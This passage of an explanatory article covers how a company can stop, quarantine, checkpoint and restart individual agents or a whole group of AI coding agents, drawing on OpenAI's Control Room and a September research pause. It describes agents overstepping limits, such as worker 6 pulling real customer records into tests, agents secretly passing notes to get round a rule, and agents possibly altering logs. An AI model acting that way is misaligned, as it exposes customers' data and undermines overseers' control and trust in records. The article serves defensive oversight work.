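NDTV quotes OpenAI's statement that the failure of the automatic stop caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". At least some of the two and a half hours that followed may therefore have been spent deciding whether to stop, and a faster switch wouldn't have saved that time. Letting the monitor trigger the stop could save it, but then false alarms would stop research too.

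Control Room also can't undo what an agent has already done or prevent it from trying something risky. Figures on the system's use and false stops are missing, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of it under different conditions. The 35 seconds is therefore the company's own figure for a system that was new in November.

### Stopping rented agents

The company in the migration can't use Control Room, which covers OpenAI's internal research. Raj reports that OpenAI already had more centralised systems for taking down the models it serves to customers. Taking down a model would presumably affect everyone who uses it, so it wouldn't be a practical way to stop one worker.

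The company could build a small version of Control Room. It would send all its agents' model requests through one gateway program, give each worker an identifier and keep a list of the workers allowed to continue. An engineer could then stop worker 6 alone or the whole migration, and the gateway would have to cut off any answer the model was still writing. With eleven agents each making a request every five seconds, the gateway would have to check about two requests a second. An ordinary server can do that without storing permissions, so a small operator may be able to stop its agents faster than OpenAI does.

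Access keys can be fail-closed too. If each worker's key expires after 15 minutes unless the harness renews it, a worker loses access when the harness breaks or somebody tells the harness not to renew. The worker could still do a lot in 15 minutes, so the company would also need a way to revoke a key immediately.

A message that a job is cancelled doesn't prove that it has stopped. On Microsoft Learn (2025), Microsoft's help site, a user of its Azure OpenAI service described cancelling a background request and finding it marked as completed a few minutes later, with the full answer available. A volunteer moderator called this a known limitation. This is only one forum thread, from July 2025, and Microsoft may have changed the behaviour since. Any company can test for it by cancelling a harmless job and checking it an hour later.

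In the migration, a late answer could overwrite a good translation. Suppose the company cancels worker 6's task, gives it to worker 7 and accepts worker 7's translation. If worker 6's answer then arrives and the orchestrator treats it as the newest version, it could replace worker 7's. The orchestrator should discard any result from a cancelled task.

### Stopping one worker out of ten

A message from the orchestrator can restart a worker, so the company has to mark worker 6 as stopped in the harness or the gateway, not just tell the orchestrator. The company also has to deal with worker 6's unfinished task, its locks and its output.

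Somebody should read the task before reassigning it. Worker 6 looked for customer data because its module's tests had none. If worker 7 receives the same task, still without that data, it may well find the same database. The new task should include artificial test data or permission to report that the tests can't pass.

Releasing a lock is risky if the agent that held it might resume. Suppose worker 6 has locked the invoice module, and the company releases the lock so that worker 7 can edit the module. If worker 6 was only paused, it could resume and overwrite worker 7's work with its old version. The company can prevent this by numbering the locks. Worker 6 has lock 41, worker 7 gets lock 42, and the repository rejects any change that arrives with number 41.

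Worker 6's output should go into quarantine, where investigators can read it but the other agents can't. Deleting it would destroy evidence, and leaving it in the shared repository would let other workers use the database address or copy the customer records. The quarantine should include messages and notes as well as code, because a worker can spread a bad idea without sharing any code.

Finally, the company has to find out what other workers took from worker 6. It can do this with the trace and the repository's history:

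| Time | Event | Affected? |
|---|---|---|
| 10:20 | Worker 4 reads worker 6's module | No, because worker 6 hasn't yet found the database |
| 10:32 | Worker 6 puts the database address in its test settings | Worker 6 is affected |
| 10:40 | Worker 2 copies those settings | Worker 2 is affected |
| 10:55 | Worker 9 reads worker 2's new tests | Worker 9 is probably affected |

The company would start with worker 6, add every worker that used its output after the problem began, then add every worker that used *their* output, and so on until there were no more workers to add. Here it would stop workers 6, 2 and 9 and let the other seven continue. The list may be too long, because a worker can read a file without using what was in it. It may also be too short if a worker passed something on through a channel that the company doesn't record.

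### When all ten have to stop

Even when the possible harm is small enough to allow a partial stop, stopping only some agents makes sense only if the company can establish that the problem is limited to them. If the mistake came from the orchestrator's instructions, every worker has it, and stopping the worker that showed it first won't help much. If all eleven agents use the same leaked key, the company has to withdraw the key from all of them. If the records are missing or the agents have altered them, nobody can know which workers are unaffected.

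Signs of unauthorised cooperation are another good reason to stop all the workers. If workers 2 and 8 are passing notes to get round a rule, other workers may have read the notes without yet acting on them. If only those two are stopped, the others could still use the notes and pursue the same goal.

If staff aren't sure how far a problem has spread, they can pause all ten workers for a few minutes without rolling anything back. A ten-minute pause loses 1.7 agent-hours (one agent-hour is an hour of one agent's work). If the trace shows that only three workers are affected, the other seven can continue from where they stopped.

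### Checkpoints for a group

Agents that do have to return to an earlier point need a checkpoint, a saved state from which to resume. The company has to save the code, each agent's instructions and conversation history, the task list, the locks, and any requests that were waiting for an answer. It should also record which model version each agent was using, since a newer version may behave differently.

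For a group of agents, the checkpoints also have to match. Suppose worker 2 tells the orchestrator at 10:15 that it has just renamed a function, and the orchestrator passes this on to worker 9. If worker 2 then goes back to its 10:00 checkpoint and worker 9 to its 10:30 checkpoint, worker 9 will use the new name but worker 2's code will still have the old one. The simplest solution is for the harness to let every agent finish its current step, save them all together and then let them continue.

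A checkpoint can also preserve the problem. If worker 8 read worker 2's note at 9:50, its 10:00 checkpoint includes the note, and the restored worker may keep following it. The company should keep several older checkpoints so it can restore one from before the trouble began. Alternatively, it can keep the good code and give it to a new worker with a clean history, although the new worker will need time to understand the code.

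### Actions that agents repeat

Restoring a checkpoint resets the agents' memory but does not undo their actions in the outside world. If an agent emailed a supplier at 10:40 and the company restores that agent to a 10:00 checkpoint, it will have no memory of the email and may send it again.

The same thing happens when an agent retries. Suppose a customer support agent sends a request to open a ticket. The ticketing system opens it, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again. If this keeps happening, one complaint could end up with 43 tickets. The agent hasn't broken any rule, but the request wasn't safe to repeat.

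Some actions are already safe to repeat. Setting a ticket's status to "closed" 43 times has the same result as doing it once. Creating a ticket can be made safe to repeat by giving the request a unique number. If the ticketing system receives the same number again, it returns the original ticket instead of opening a new one.

The harness should derive the number from the complaint and reuse it for every attempt. If the agent invents a new number each time, the system can't recognise duplicates. Comparing the text isn't reliable either, because a model may write "Invoice export fails" on one attempt and "Customer can't export invoices" on the next.

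The harness should also keep a log of actions on outside systems, and restoring a checkpoint should leave this log unchanged. The harness writes one entry before each action and another once the action succeeds. After a restart, an agent can skip any action the log lists as complete. If an action has only the first entry, it may or may not have happened, so the harness should check with the outside system before trying again.

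### Actions that nobody can undo

When an agent has done something wrong that nobody can undo, the company needs a compensating action, a new step that offsets it as far as possible.

| What the agent did | Possible compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Opened 43 tickets | Merge them into one | Wasted staff time, and perhaps 43 emails to the customer |
| Paid a supplier twice | Ask for the money back | A delay, and the risk that the supplier refuses |
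| Sent a wrong price to a customer | Send a correction | The customer may hold the company to the first price |
| Deleted live data | Restore a backup | Any changes since the backup are lost |
| Published an access key | Replace the key | Whatever somebody did with it in the meantime |
| Leaked customer records | Get copies taken down and tell the customers | The information may still be in circulation |

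Leaks are usually the hardest to compensate for, as OpenAI found with its model's NanoGPT submission.

If an agent took several connected steps, the company should usually compensate for them in reverse order. For example, if the agent opened a customer account and then charged the customer, the company should refund the charge before closing the account, because the refund may need the account. The compensating actions must also be safe to repeat, or a second interruption could lead to a second refund. A person should probably approve any expensive ones, since an agent that misunderstood the situation may misunderstand the repair as well.

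### The cost of stopping one worker or all ten

Suppose the company saves a checkpoint every hour and an alarm is equally likely at any time. Going back to the last checkpoint then loses 30 minutes of work on average. If a review takes another 30 minutes, each stopped worker loses an average of one hour. Stopping all ten workers therefore loses 10 agent-hours, compared with 1 for stopping a single worker.

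If the company stops *k* workers, saves a checkpoint every *c* hours and takes *r* hours to review an alarm, it loses an average of k × (c/2 + r) agent-hours.

| Response | Average loss in agent-hours |
|---|---|
| Stop one worker and roll it back | 1 |
| Stop three affected workers and roll them back | 3 |
| Pause all ten, but roll back only one | 5.5 |
| Stop all ten and roll them back, with a checkpoint every 10 minutes | 5.8 |
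| Stop all ten and roll them back, with a 10-minute review | 6.7 |
| Stop all ten and roll them back | 10 |

These figures assume that the monitor notices the problem immediately, the last checkpoint is clean, restarting takes no time, and the other workers don't need anything from the stopped ones. They also leave out the orchestrator, the reviewer's wages and any harm the agents did.

The first assumption matters a lot. If the company takes three hours to discover the problem, it has to go back to a checkpoint from before the problem began. Each affected worker then loses three more hours of work, so stopping all ten loses 40 agent-hours instead of 10.

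The assumption that workers don't depend on one another could also be wrong. If the other nine are waiting for worker 6's module, stopping worker 6 for an hour could hold up all ten. The company can reduce this risk by having the orchestrator keep some independent tasks in reserve.

A partial stop can also miss workers that the problem has already reached. Suppose the company stops only worker 6, then discovers two hours later that the problem had spread to all ten workers. They all have to go back to the original checkpoint, and the total loss is about 30 agent-hours. If the chance of this is *p*, a partial stop loses an average of 1 + 29*p* agent-hours, compared with 10 for stopping everyone at the start. Stopping one worker therefore loses less work on average as long as *p* is below about 31%. This threshold counts only lost work, so the company should accept a much smaller chance if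 the undetected problem might be a continuing leak of customer data.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a rollback, but saving them takes time. Suppose a worker saves every *c* hours, each save interrupts it for *s* hours, and it has to roll back once every *m* hours on average. Saving then takes *s/c* of the worker's time, and rollbacks lose about *c/(2m)*. The total is lowest when *c* is the square root of *2sm*. If a save takes one minute and a rollback happens every 20 hours, the best interval is about 49 minutes, so hourly checkpoints are close to ideal. If rollbacks happen every five hours, the best interval is about 24 minutes.

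Better records may shorten the review. When it restored access to its long-running model, OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions, see the actions taken and follow the monitor's interventions. It hasn't reported how much time this saved. But if such records cut the migration's review from 30 minutes to 10, the project would lose a third less time when all ten workers are stopped.

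### Practising the stop

A company doesn't know whether it can stop its agents until it has tried. Homeland Security News Wire recommends a stand-down drill. For a group of agents, the drill is more useful if it tests the connections between them as well as each agent.

The company could test its stop procedure halfway through a small job, using artificial data. An engineer would have worker 6 start a harmless script that writes the time to a file every second. Whoever is on duty would then stop worker 6, ideally at night or at a weekend, when the people who built the system aren't there. The engineer would record when the order was given, when worker 6 last received model output, when it last used a tool and when the script wrote its last line. If the script is still writing an hour later, the stop reached the model but not everything worker 6 had started.

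Next, the orchestrator would send a message to worker 6, which should stay stopped. The engineer would try worker 6's old key and check that the services refuse it, then look for late results from cancelled requests. The drill should end with a restart from a checkpoint, during which the engineer checks that no emails, tickets or payments are repeated.

The company should also switch off its control gateway during a drill. If the gateway is fail-closed, all eleven agents should stop receiving model output. A separate drill should stop the whole job with one command, because stopping the agents one by one gives the later ones more time to act and perhaps restart the earlier ones.

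A successful drill is evidence only about the system as it was that day. A new model, tool or type of access key can open a route the drill didn't test, so it makes sense to repeat the drill after such changes. It also makes sense to record the date of the last successful drill and the names of the people who can order a stop outside working hours.

### Restarting in stages

The company in the migration could restart its workers in stages, as OpenAI did with its research jobs after the Hugging Face attack. It might first restart one worker without database access, then the workers the problem hadn't affected, and finally the rest.

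Each stage needs a check that the agents could fail. Suppose that before the halt, a worker tried something forbidden about once in 1,000 actions. Even if the repair did nothing, a restarted worker would have an 82% chance of completing 200 actions without a problem, so a quiet first hour is weak evidence that the repair worked. A better check would recreate the conditions that caused the trouble, by giving the worker tests that fail for lack of data and putting a fake customer database within its reach. This check needs several runs, because one good result might be luck.

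It should also check that it has dealt with the cause, which OpenAI hadn't done when it restarted its cyber evaluations in July.

If one worker runs alone for an hour during a staged restart while nine wait, the company loses nine agent-hours, almost as much as in the original stop. That delay is reasonable after a leak of customer data but excessive after a false alarm or a loop. If the company stopped only one worker, a careful restart loses far less time because the others are already working.

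### Whether any of this reduces downtime

No published study seems to have measured whether partial stops and checkpoints shorten interruptions to work by groups of agents. A useful study would compare similar jobs with and without them. It would count repeated problems as well as hours lost, because restarting too early could otherwise appear to reduce a company's downtime.

Partial stops and checkpoints should help because both limit how much work a company loses, and many other computer systems use them for this purpose. But agents are harder to restart than ordinary programs. They may take different steps the second time, and their saved histories may include the idea that caused the problem.

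The September pause suggests that stopping a run faster does little to reduce total downtime after a serious incident. If Control Room had stopped the run instantly, it would have saved about two and a half hours of an 11-day pause, or less than 1%.

Stopping an agent faster is still valuable because it gives the agent less time to do harm. It could also reduce downtime, if a laboratory that can reliably stop one job feels less need to pause all of them. But even with a reliable way to stop a single job, OpenAI would still have needed the September pause, because many jobs shared the services it had to repair.
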